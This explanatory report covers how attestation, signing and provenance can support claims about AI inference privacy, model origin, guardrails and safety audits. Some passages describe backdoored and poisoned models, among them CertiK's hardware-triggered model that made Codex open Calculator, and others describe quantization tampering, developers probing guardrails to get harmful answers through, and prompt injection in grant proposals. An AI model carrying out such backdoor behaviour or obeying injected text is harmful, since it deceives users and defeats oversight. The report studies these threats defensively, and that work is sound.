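The clinic's program first checks the signatures. It already has AMD's root public key, which it uses to verify the certificate for an intermediate key. It then uses the intermediate key to verify the certificate for this chip's key, and the chip's key to verify the report. A vendor that imitated the chip in software would fail this check, because AMD would not have certified its key. The program checks the GPU's report in the same way, starting from NVIDIA's root key, and compares it with NVIDIA's reference values.

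The program then recomputes *d* from its own *n* and the *K* and *g* it received, and compares the result with the signed *d*. A report with an old nonce would fail this check.

The program also compares *m* with the reference value for approved software. If the vendor had added a line of code that saves prompts to disk, *m* would have changed. A separate check rejects processor firmware that is too old, since later versions may fix serious flaws.

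Including *K* in the hash lets the clinic detect a substituted key. Without it, a dishonest operator could get a genuine report from an approved server, pass it on with its own public key, and decrypt whatever the clinic sent. With *K* in the hash, replacing the key would make the clinic's *d* differ from the signed one. So when every check passes, the clinic can encrypt the notes so that only the approved program can decrypt them. The operator can still carry the encrypted notes across its network, but it can't read them.

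Some products already do nearly all of this. The company sol pbc makes a journalling app that normally runs its AI model on the user's own computer, but it offers to run the same model on Microsoft's cloud for people with older machines. As jer and extro explain in *confidential processing* (2026), before the app sends even a login credential, it checks AMD's signature, a fresh statement from a virtual TPM about what the server booted, and the GPU's evidence. If any check fails, the app sends nothing.

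The company builds the reference values into the app's open-source release, so it can't change them without publishing a new version. Anyone can see the values, but that doesn't mean they are good ones. Cohere instead uses Intel Trust Authority, a verification service that saves customers from writing their own checks but that they also have to trust.

The extra computation can be small. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes a prototype that ran encrypted chats on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Protection added just under 1% to the response time for a model with about 32 billion parameters and inputs of about 8,000 tokens. The group warns that nobody has audited the code, and the figure may not carry over to small models, short prompts or services that spread one model across many GPUs. Still, the result suggests that slow hardware is not the main obstacle. Keeping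 reference values correct through every software update is probably harder.

### Releasing a key only after attestation

A failed check protects the clinic only if the clinic's program refuses to continue. A developer might write the program to log a warning and send the prompt anyway. Attestation-gated key release avoids this problem. The server receives encrypted data, and a separate service called a key broker gives it the decryption key only after a successful attestation. Unapproved software can still start, but it can't decrypt the data.

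This can protect model weights as well as prompts. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* gives the example of a developer that spends millions of dollars training a model and wants to license it to a customer to run on the customer's own servers. If the developer handed over the weights, the customer could copy them and stop paying.

Instead, the developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the customer's storage. It gives the key to a broker, along with a policy that lists the approved software. The customer's server starts a TEE, loads the encrypted weights and sends the broker an attestation. If the attestation satisfies the policy, the broker sends the key, and the software decrypts the weights in protected memory. A server that runs a different program, or the right program with different settings, doesn't get the key. The broker runs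 in a TEE too, because anyone who could read its memory could steal the key.

Identifying the program precisely enough is the difficult part. An attestation usually covers what a virtual machine contained at launch. Confidential AI runs its services on Kubernetes, a system that starts and stops small packages of software called containers on a shared machine. Because containers start after launch, two different ones on the same machine have identical attestations. If the broker relied on the launch measurement alone, any container on an approved machine could obtain another container's secrets. Confidential AI had to create an identity for each workload and bind it to the attestation through a data field like the one that holds *d*.

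The same problem complicates Fortanix's statement that attestation can prove which model is answering a customer. Attestation can prove this if the measurement includes the weights or if approved software checks their hash when it loads them. If the software loads whatever file the operator supplies, the operator can swap the model without changing the measurement.

When a company serves its own secret model to outside customers, it needs to protect the model's weights, and the customers need to protect their prompts. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a design in which the model's owner releases the decryption key only to an attested machine, which then decrypts the weights. Customers should likewise check the machine before they send prompts. Red Hat calls this mutual attestation, a term it takes from a paper that Anthropic co-wrote.

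Key release has limits. The broker enforces whatever policy it has, so anyone who can edit the policy can also admit new software. If the vendor controls the policy for its customers' prompts, customers need some way to see when that policy changes. The broker also can't take back a key it has already released, though it can refuse the next request.

### Private inference at Apple

Private inference combines these methods to run a model on data that the service's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. The best-known deployed example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Its servers use Apple's own chips and a stripped-down operating system with no remote login for administrators. Apple designed them to delete a user's data after answering the request.

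Apple records the measurement of every production software release in a public transparency log. Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks the servers' attestations and encrypts the request so that only servers whose software appears in the log can decrypt it. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, which makes it harder to steer a particular person's requests to a compromised server.

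Researchers can download the software images, compare their hashes with the log and run the software in a virtual environment that Apple provides. Apple has published the source code for some components, but researchers have to work from compiled programs, which are much harder to read, for most of the system. Outsiders can therefore find out which software Apple has approved for its servers and look for code that stores or leaks data.

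Apple still makes the chip, the server software and the phone software that checks the evidence, so the attestations give little protection to a customer who thinks Apple might forge them. The log does make it hard for Apple to secretly give one server different software, because phones would refuse to use that server unless Apple added the software to the log, where researchers could find it. The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* points out that users must also trust the companies that run the relays. It contrasts such systems with end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient can read a message.

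A log is much less useful if nobody can examine the software behind the hashes. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for similar services on widely available hardware, makes this criticism of Google's Private AI Compute. Google has released neither the source code nor a compiled program for inspection, so a matching hash would identify software that outsiders cannot judge.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's designs

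In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, published a design meant to keep users' data private and make the model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes tools for processing encrypted data that is "only readable within servers that can prove themselves trustworthy". Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* treats the confidentiality of the data and of the model as separate problems, and builds on the isolation and attestation that TEEs provide.

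*OpenPcc* describes this paper as a high-level overview without an implementation that others could deploy. Outsiders can check the paper's reasoning, but a customer who wants to check Claude needs an attestation from the server that handles their prompt, which a design paper can't provide.

*OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a different approach that Anthropic announced for businesses in September 2026. The data that Anthropic's safety monitoring needs stays in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Automated monitoring sends its findings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data. Anthropic planned to make this fully available later that autumn at no charge. A customer can inspect the stored data and withdraw the keys, but this doesn't rule out another copy elsewhere.

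OpenAI began in a similar way in August 2026, when it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across many related requests, such as repeated attempts to get around a safeguard. Customers either store the content themselves or leave it with OpenAI, encrypted with keys that OpenAI's staff don't have. If the system detects a risk, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert, while the customer gets the details. The August announcement doesn't mention attestation, so it gave customers no way to confirm that OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity. The scanning program has to read the text to scan it, so customers need evidence about this program as well as the one that runs the model.

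OpenAI's Private Inference is closer to Apple's system. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI introduced its wider privacy programme at a developer event on 29 September. On 25 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of business customers was testing the feature. Prompts and responses stay encrypted outside what OpenAI calls attested confidential environments, and its own engineers are not supposed to be able to read them during processing. OpenAI lists the product as an alpha (early test) version and has not said when it will be generally available. 凤凰网 adds that OpenAI has not announced a price.

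Attestation is part of the design, so customers in the test should be able to check more than a written promise. How much more they can check depends on whether OpenAI lets outsiders examine the software behind its reference values, and on whether customers' own programs do the checking. The test covers only selected businesses, so the public can't yet examine the software or run the checks for an ordinary ChatGPT conversation.

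Some smaller providers already let outsiders inspect more. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes services such as Phala and NEAR AI, which publish source code and hashes of the software they build from it. Public logs keep old attestations and code changes, so an auditor can work out later which software was running on a given day. Volunteers do most of this auditing, and they have missed serious flaws.

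Even an open system protects only the prompts that go through it. The Phala server that an attacker read requests from in November was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so the TEE wasn't protecting it. Miller writes that a TEE "only helps if it's used". An app would probably have kept its prompts away from that server if it had run the checks in the clinic example and sent nothing when one failed.

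## How can claims about a model's origin be tied to the model file?

A server's attestation can include a hash of the model's weights. The hash identifies the file, but it doesn't show who made the model, what data it learned from, or whether someone altered it after training. A machine that loads the file later can't measure these things, so the system that made the model has to record them at the time, sign the record (called provenance), and tie it to the file.

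### A signed statement about a file

The open-source project in-toto publishes a common format for these records. Its *Statement layer specification* defines four fields, shown below for an invented model. The hashes are shortened, and plain words replace the web addresses that the format uses as identifiers.

```
{
  "_type": "in-toto statement, version 1",
  "subject": [
    {"name": "clinic-model", "digest": {"sha256": "9f2c...41"}}
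  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance, version 1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "fine-tuning job",
      "externalParameters": {"script": "train.py"},
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"name": "base-model", "digest": {"sha256": "c07a...8e"}},
        {"name": "training-data", "digest": {"sha256": "51bd...f3"}}
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {"builder": {"id": "Example Cloud training service"}}
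  }
}
```

The subject identifies the file, and the predicate contains the claim about it. Here the claim is that Example Cloud's service made the file by running train.py on a particular base model and dataset. The service signs the whole statement. A clinic that downloads the model checks the signature, hashes its own copy and looks for that hash in the subject. Because in-toto matches files purely by hash, the statement still applies if the file is renamed, and it doesn't apply to a different model with the same name.

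The predicate's layout comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for recording how software was built. The customer must trust the builder, which in SLSA includes the hardware and people behind the service as well as its software. Customers should accept only particular pairs of signer and builder, because otherwise anyone with a key could sign a statement that names a respectable builder. The list of dependencies is only "best effort", so a valid statement could omit a second dataset.

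SLSA's *Build* specification sets out four levels, which differ in how hard it is to forge the provenance.

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | Provenance exists, but may be incomplete or unsigned | Catches mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| L2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | Reveals tampering after the build |
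| L3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the user's build steps | Prevents tampering during the build |

At L3, a developer's training script can't reach the key that signs the provenance, much as the vendor in the retention example couldn't reach the security chip's key. But a company that trains a model on its own cluster also runs the builder, so however well it isolates the key, the provenance is still the company's signed statement about itself.

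### Signing a model

Model signing usually supports the simpler claim that a particular publisher released these files. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, introduced a format for this called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that a signing program hashes every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer. The program lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest once. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine new weights with an old configuration and every signature would still be valid.

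The publisher can sign with its own key or use Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account and gets a short-lived certificate for that identity. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) documentation, the service also records each signature in a public transparency log, so publishers can watch for signatures made by others in their name. The customer still has to know which identity to expect. OMS also accepts bare keys, but a valid signature from an unknown key shows only that somebody signed the files.

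NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. A customer can download one of these models from any website and still detect whether someone has changed it. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the model before publication.

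The paper acknowledges that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It also makes the odd claim that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature could help a company show that someone else tampered with its model, but it could also help prove that a harmful model came from the company.

### AI bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what a product contains. CycloneDX is a common format for software, and the version in Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) also covers machine learning models. CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* gives a sample bill of materials for a text-to-speech model, listing the older model it was derived from and referring to its training data. If someone found a backdoor in the older model, a hospital with such lists could search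 them for every product derived from that model.

The sample identifies the older model by name and version but gives no hash, so a different file with the same name and version would also match. A publisher can add hashes and sign the list, but the publisher still chooses what the entries say.

Most publishers don't list their training data. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, and found that only 7.1% had a training dataset listed in their metadata. Only 29.6% had a base model listed, though some of the others may not have been built from one.

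### One hash for a whole training set

A dataset's name is weak evidence because its contents can change under the same name. A developer can commit to millions of documents with a single root hash by using a Merkle tree, the structure behind the transparency logs described earlier.

The toy hash from the TPM example can illustrate this. It triples the first number, adds the second and keeps the last two digits. Suppose four documents have the hashes 12, 45, 30 and 27. The first pair hashes to 81 and the second to 17 (from 117). Those two results hash to 60 (from 260), which is the root that the developer signs and publishes.

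An auditor later asks whether the third document was in the set. The developer supplies that document and two numbers, 27 and 81, but not the other three documents. The auditor hashes the document to get 30, combines 27 with 30 to get 17, and combines 81 with 17 to get 60, which matches the root. If the developer had altered the document so that its hash was 31, the auditor would have got 63 instead of 60.

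*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes using this method for AI training data. Its sample record covers 15 million documents, and proving that one of them is in the set takes about 24 hashes. The record also has an "all_licensed" field set to true. The signature covers that field, but nothing in the tree shows that the documents are licensed.

A membership proof can show that a document is in the set, but the lack of a proof doesn't show that the document was left out. An author who suspects that a developer used her book depends on the developer to produce the proof. Even one extra space in a copy of the book would also give it a different hash.

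Sun and Evans (2026), in *Composable Attestation*, extend the idea to whole AI systems, with one root for the hardware, software libraries, model weights and other components. They aim to let an operator replace or add one component without attesting all the others again. The paper presents a formal framework and reports no experiments.

When a level of the tree has an odd number of hashes, the paper's printed algorithm pairs the last one with itself, so the lists A, B, C and A, B, C, C have the same root. The paper also suggests sorting the hashes so that the order of components doesn't matter, but a new component could then fall in the middle and change most of the pairs above it, losing much of the saving.

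### From training data to a running model

Sharif proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data to each answer. Every record includes a hash of the one before it, so an auditor can trace an answer back through the chain.

| Link | What the signed record contains | How the link can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Data to weights | The hash of the weights and of the training-data record | The developer trained on other data as well |
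| Weights to compressed version | Hashes of both versions and of the compression tool, with the error in each layer | Someone made a small, targeted change within the permitted error |
| Model to deployment | The hash of the weights, a key for signing answers, and a hardware attestation | The attested software loads whatever file the operator supplies |
| Deployment to answer | Hashes of the weights, the request and the answer | Whoever holds the key signs another model's answer |

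This document is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF. Its first version expired on 2 October 2026. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026), a similar draft by a Huawei researcher, proposes standard fields for a model's parameters and the origin of its training data. Both drafts are individual proposals, and neither is a standard or endorsed by the IETF.

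The first link, from training data to weights, is the hardest to check. A developer can commit to a clean dataset, train on it plus a million pirated books, and sign a record that links the resulting weights to the clean dataset. All the hashes and signatures would be valid. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) says that current approaches lack efficient ways to bind training-data attestations to the resulting models. An independent training service could attest which files it loaded, but few models have such a record. The last link, from weights to answer, has a similar weakness unless the answer comes with a mathematical proof that those weights produced it.

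### Compressed copies

Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantized version, in which each weight takes perhaps 4 bits instead of 16. Someone other than the developer usually makes this version. The developer's signature doesn't cover the new file, and a signature from whoever quantized it shows only where the new file came from.

An outsider could check the compressed file by repeating the compression and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a popular format for these files. Two had no GGUF weights. None of the other 198 recorded enough about the software and machine used for an outsider to repeat the compression reliably, although the original weights and calibration data appeared to be available for 148.

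The machine matters because processors round numbers differently. To compute *a* × *b* + *c*, some processors round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others round only once. The difference is tiny, but it can change which compressed value the software picks.

The zero out of 198 reflects missing records, not files that are impossible to reproduce. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four well-documented repositories. They reproduced one using only the information on the repositories' pages and the standard settings, but seven exactly, on an ordinary PC processor, after they supplied the rounding setting and the precision of each part of the model. They couldn't recreate the calibration data they tested, so publishers would have to supply that file and sign its hash.

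Without an exact match, an outsider has to judge whether the differences could have arisen without tampering. Liu and Tsai estimate that an attacker could make roughly two million small, scattered changes to a model with about 1.5 billion parameters without exceeding the variation between honestly produced copies. Their statistical tests also missed a few targeted changes that made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The error limits in Sharif's draft are open to the same kind of attack.

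Turning off the combined rounding step made the main compressed formats identical on the two platforms that Liu and Tsai tested. It raised the model's prediction error by about 0.06%, too small to distinguish from chance. This seems a very good trade, but llama.cpp, the software they studied, didn't turn the step off by default as of September 2026.

### A gate for incoming models

Signatures and provenance protect a company only if someone checks them before using the model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automated "promotion gate" that a model must pass before a company trains, fine-tunes or deploys it. The gate can also check datasets and software packages. It matches claims about the model with controls it can enforce.

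| Claim | Control |
|---|---|
| This publisher made this file in this way | Verify the hash, the signature and any provenance |
| The file format is safe to load | Reject formats that can run code when a program opens them |
| The package contains no malicious code | Scan its files and the software it depends on |
| The model needs only certain permissions | Restrict its access to networks, files and processors |

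The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records why. In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and requests a safer format or better provenance. If the company also opens the model in an isolated test environment and the model tries to contact an outside server, the gate can block the model.

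Tan and colleagues' paper is a position paper, and they have only planned the evaluation. They intend to test the gate on compromised packages, malicious files and models with backdoors, and to count the attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100% on that measure, so their planned count of false alarms on harmless models is just as important. Because so few developers declare even their models' training data, a strict gate could leave staff with a long queue of quarantined models, which they might start approving without proper checks.

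### Valid signatures on harmful models

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A developer can sign a model without knowing that it contains a backdoor. Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested. In a training set of 15 million documents, that is one in 60,000. Each of the 250 would have a valid membership proof, because the tree shows only that the developer included the document in the training set.

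Repeating the compression doesn't help if the original weights are malicious. Researchers have built models that behave normally at full precision and misbehave once compressed. As Liu and Tsai point out, an honest outsider who repeated the compression would get exactly the same harmful file.

Even a test of the exact file can miss a backdoor. *Weight2Shell*, published by the security company CertiK on 25 November 2026, describes a model that the company's researchers trained to exploit small differences in how machines do arithmetic. They typed the same greeting into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had permission to run commands. Codex opened the Calculator app when the model ran on a Mac, but only replied politely when it ran on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. The weight files on the two machines had matching SHA-256 hashes, and the model's code never checked which device it was on.

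This was a demonstration on two machines, not an attack found in use, and opening a calculator is harmless. But an auditor who tested the model only on the A100 could have approved it, and the hash would still have matched for every Mac user who checked it. CertiK recommends auditing a model on the hardware where it will run. An attested test result should therefore identify the hardware and numerical software as well as the weights.

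## Can a provider prove that a guardrail ran or that a safety test was passed?

The weight file in CertiK's demonstration matched its hash on both machines, but the model behaved differently on each. Customers mostly care about behaviour. They may want to know that a guardrail checked the answer they just received, or that the model did well on a safety test. A hash of the weights can't support either claim, because both are about what a computer did with the model. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can support them if the program it measures runs the guardrail or test and includes the result in the signed report.

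### A proof for each answer

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as web search. An agent's developer might advertise a guardrail and then leave it out or misconfigure it. Publishing the whole agent would let users check, but developers want to keep their agents' instructions secret.

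Jin and colleagues therefore divide the software into a public wrapper program and the developer's private agent. The wrapper contains the guardrail and its settings, and all the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls pass through it. The TEE measures the wrapper before the wrapper loads the agent, so the measurement is the same whichever agent the developer supplies. This keeps the agent secret, though it was a weakness when a customer wanted to know which model was answering. The wrapper applies the guardrail to any agent it loads.

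When a user sends a prompt *x*, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and gets a response *r*. It computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*) and asks the TEE for an attestation that covers both *d* and the wrapper's measurement *m*. The user then makes three checks:

1. The signature leads back to the TEE's manufacturer or cloud provider.
2. *m* equals the measurement that the user computes from the wrapper's published code.
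3. *d* equals the hash of the prompt the user sent and the response the user received.

If the developer generated a different answer without the guardrail, no genuine attestation would contain that answer's hash. An attestation reused from another answer would fail the third check. If the developer added a line to the wrapper to skip the guardrail, *m* would change and the attestation would fail the second check.

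The team built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run tools and chat on messaging platforms, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the model and an AWS Nitro Enclave as the TEE. They altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100 and the response in another 100. Verification caught every change. This shows that they connected the hashes and signatures correctly, but they didn't test an agent that tries to break out of the wrapper.

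Running in the enclave made the guardrail checks and the responses 25% to 38% slower. On one set of prompts, the average response took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Each attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and verifying it took the user 5 milliseconds.

The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small server that can run OpenClaw without an enclave. It cost more mostly because it was larger, since the enclave has to hold the whole system in memory. Over a 30-day month, that is about $138 instead of $7.50, which a business could easily afford but a hobbyist might not.

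The team's demonstration on the messaging app Telegram signs a hash of the response without the prompt, so a developer could take an attested "Yes, you can afford to lose that" from a conversation about $20 and show it to someone who asked about $20,000. Each proof also covers only one answer. A developer could run the guarded agent for users who ask for proof and an unguarded one for everyone else, so users need a proof for every answer they intend to rely on.

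### When the guardrail itself fails

Jin and colleagues also measured how well their two guardrails worked. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, missed 46% of the unsafe examples from ToxicChat, a collection of user messages to a chatbot. The system could have issued a valid proof for each of those misses. Of the examples Llama Guard 3 flagged, 41% were safe. Loki, a fact-checking tool, caught 81% of the false answers in another dataset but rejected 39% of the true ones.

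These error rates can matter more than the proof. If the control in the earlier example with 1,000 vendors is a guardrail that catches 54% of unsafe messages, a given unsafe message has a 44% chance of being caught with a typed claim and a 54% chance with an attestation. With a guardrail that catches 90%, the chance would be 73% even with only a typed claim, so the customer would gain more from a better guardrail than from proof that the weaker one ran.

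A malicious developer can also defeat the guardrail. Users have to be able to read its code, so the developer can read it too, and can privately test phrasings until a harmful answer gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting valid proofs. They conclude that nobody should advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety, and recommend that users ask for guardrails that researchers have tested and attacked in public. Most users would then have to rely on the researchers' judgement.

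The wrapper can have flaws of its own. In the demonstration, a small service inside the enclave signs whatever text the agent gives it. If an agent could run its own commands there, it might get a signature on an answer that the guardrail never checked. The team suggests letting developers supply only text prompts, which the enclave can't execute as code.

A less obvious weakness is that Llama Guard didn't run inside the enclave. The wrapper sent text to it through OpenRouter, so the attestation covered the code that made the request but not the model that replied. The wrapper can check that it reached the real OpenRouter, but the user still has to trust OpenRouter and the provider behind it to run the right model. Running the guardrail model in the same enclave, or in another one that the wrapper checks, would remove the need for this trust.

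Mathematical analysis of guardrails also gives reason for caution. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, the largest based on Llama-3.1-8B. It marked out regions of each classifier's internal representation that correspond to harmful content, then checked whether any point in those regions would count as safe. It found such points in all three classifiers, with every way of drawing the regions that it tried. Some of these points may not correspond to any sentence a person could type, but they mean that none of the three classifiers could be guaranteed to block everything in the regions it was supposed to cover.

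### A secret model and a secret test

A safety test done before release raises a different problem. The developer doesn't want to give the auditor the model's weights, and the auditor doesn't want the developer to see the test, since the developer could train the model on the answers. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose that both parties send their secrets to a TEE, which runs the test and signs the result:

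1. The TEE starts from a public software image, creates a key pair, and attests to the image and the public key.
2. The developer checks this attestation and encrypts the model so that only the TEE can read it.
3. The auditor makes the same check and sends the test questions and the code that marks the answers, also encrypted.
4. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the model's code or the auditor's code from interfering with the program that signs the result.
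5. The TEE publishes a single overall score, with an attestation that covers the hashes of the model and the test, in a transparency log. It then shuts down.

According to the paper's text, the final attestation includes the score, but the pseudocode signs only the two hashes. A programmer who followed the pseudocode would leave the score unsigned, so anyone could publish a better score alongside a genuine attestation.

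A second TEE lets a user check later that the model answering them is the one that passed. It downloads the audit's attestations from the log and includes them in its own. When the developer loads a model, this TEE hashes it and shuts down if the hash differs from the audited model's. The user checks the TEE, sends an encrypted prompt, and gets a response with an attestation covering the model's hash, the prompt, the response and the audit score. If the response is dangerous, the user can show a regulator signed evidence that a model with that score produced it.

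The scheme also covers compression, which is useful because few publishers record enough detail for an outsider to repeat the compression. The TEE can compress the model and attest that the copy with one hash was made from the original with the other. Schnabl and colleagues suggest auditing the compressed copy and treating the result as a valid approximation for the full model. This is risky because compression can change how a model behaves. It would be safer to audit the version that users will receive.

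The team tested the scheme with Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to about 4 bits per weight, in an AWS Nitro Enclave. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, XSum tests summarization, and ToxicChat, the only safety test of the three in the usual sense, includes attempts to provoke harmful answers.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic responses |
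|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of ordinary cores and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times the GPU's cost is for the four ordinary cores, not the enclave. At 1.84 tokens per second, the enclave would take 15 hours to generate 100,000 tokens, compared with about eight minutes on the GPU.

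This overhead arose mostly because the enclave had no GPU, a limitation that newer hardware has largely removed. Schnabl and colleagues expected an overhead of perhaps five times with a protected GPU, but noted that protection didn't yet extend to several GPUs at once. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts the links between GPUs, so a TEE can now hold models too large for a single GPU.

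Both the guardrail proof and the secure audit depend on public software that users or auditors can read. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes a way to cover secret software. One TEE compiles the source code and signs a record that links the code's hash to the finished program's measurement. A second TEE runs automated checks on the same code and signs the results. These checks could include a code review by an AI model and fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs to see whether it fails. A customer could then confirm that the running program came from code that passed, without reading the code or trusting a human reviewer's summary. But the customer would still have to decide whether those checks could have found a problem such as a line of code that saves prompts.

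### Training data, accuracy and fairness

Developers often report safety scores in a model card, a short document that describes a model's training data, test results and intended uses. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that makes these cards verifiable. A short program called a measurer runs inside an Intel SGX enclave, calculates one entry for the card, and gets a signature over the result and the hashes of the model and data used to produce it.

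Different measurers can calculate a model's accuracy, compare its results for men and women, or report the proportions of each in the training data. Another measurer trains the model inside the enclave and signs a record that links the resulting weights to the training data. This provides the link between data and weights that is missing from Sharif's chain of records, because any undeclared data would have to pass through the enclave, where it would change the dataset's hash.

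A signed figure is reliable only if the measurer and the data are, so Laminator also relies on outside certifiers. A certifier can vouch that a test dataset is suitable, or that a measurer with a particular hash calculates accuracy. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model can reveal about any one person. An attestation can confirm that a developer ran a differential privacy program, but not that the program works.

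Duddu and colleagues tested only small models, the largest with under 15 million parameters. Attesting their training or accuracy added at most 0.35% to the running time, but attesting a single prediction added between 40% and nearly 4,000%, because the hardware took about 29 milliseconds to sign and the smallest model answered in under a millisecond. They propose having the hardware attest to a signing key once, then using that key to sign each prediction in software. The times in the paper's table put the remaining overhead at 17% to 117%, although the same table lists it as 0.17% to 1.17%. Most of this is time spent hashing the model again for each prediction, which a service could avoid by keeping the model in protected memory.

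*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a later system from some of the same researchers, extends this to language models and GPUs. It combines an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 and can attest to training, fine-tuning, compression, test scores and whole chat sessions.

A language model's training data may not fit in protected memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk, and the program reads its records in random order. The server's operator could change a record after the program hashes the dataset but before it uses that record. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record when reading it, multiplies the hashes together, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime.

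Suppose three records have the hashes 3, 5 and 7, and the prime is 11. Their product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11, whatever order the program reads them in. If the operator replaced the third record with one whose hash was 8, the product would be 120 and the remainder 10. The system also hashes each record together with its position in the dataset, so the operator can't secretly supply the right records in the wrong positions.

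The extra work made little difference to long tasks. Fine-tuning models of 4 to 8 billion parameters took at most about 2% longer. Running the MMLU test on Llama-3.1-8B took 7.9 minutes instead of 7.7 with the test data in memory, and 8.8 instead of 7.8 with the data on disk. These comparisons don't show how much the TEE itself slows the work, since both versions ran in one. Still, producing a signed test score no longer takes the hours of processing that Schnabl and colleagues faced.

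Short tasks slowed down proportionally more. One answer from Llama took 43 seconds instead of 15, mainly because the system had to hash 15 gigabytes of weights. In a session of 50 prompts, which needed only one hash, the total time rose from 227 seconds to 256, or about 13%.

Attested training is much less advanced than attested testing. The largest model that Chantasantitam and colleagues trained from scratch was the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which they trained on a single GPU. They leave training across many machines, which developers of the largest models need, to future work.

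### Attested grant decisions

Applicants for public money have a similar interest in knowing which system judged them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a funding agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. If the agency published the model and its scoring rules, applicants could tailor their proposals to the model instead of describing good research, but if it kept them secret, a rejected applicant couldn't tell whether the agency had used the rules it said it would use.

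In Bicakci's design, the agency first publishes the hashes of the approved model, scoring rules and prompt in a transparency log. It then runs the evaluation in a TEE, which signs a record containing the hash of the applicant's original file, the hash of the cleaned-up text the model received, the measurement of the model and rules, the time and the scores. An auditor or appeal board can compare the record with the published hashes and the original file. If an official later changed a 6 to an 8, the signature would no longer match. The record doesn't cover the final decision, which a human panel makes.

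The cleaning step guards against prompt injection, in which an applicant hides instructions in text that a model will read. For example, an applicant might use white letters on a white page to instruct the model to award full marks. The agency's software removes hidden text and logs anything suspicious. This happens outside the TEE, so the attestation doesn't show that the software removed only what it should have. To check this, an auditor has to repeat the cleaning on the original file and confirm that it gives the same hash.

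Bicakci acknowledges a conflict of interest when the agency maintains the list of approved hashes, and would prefer an independent body to hold it. Even then, the record would show only that the agency applied its rules, not that the rules were fair. The paper presents a design but no prototype or measurements, so it doesn't show how often honest evaluations would fail the checks, for example because two versions of the cleaning software treat a document differently.

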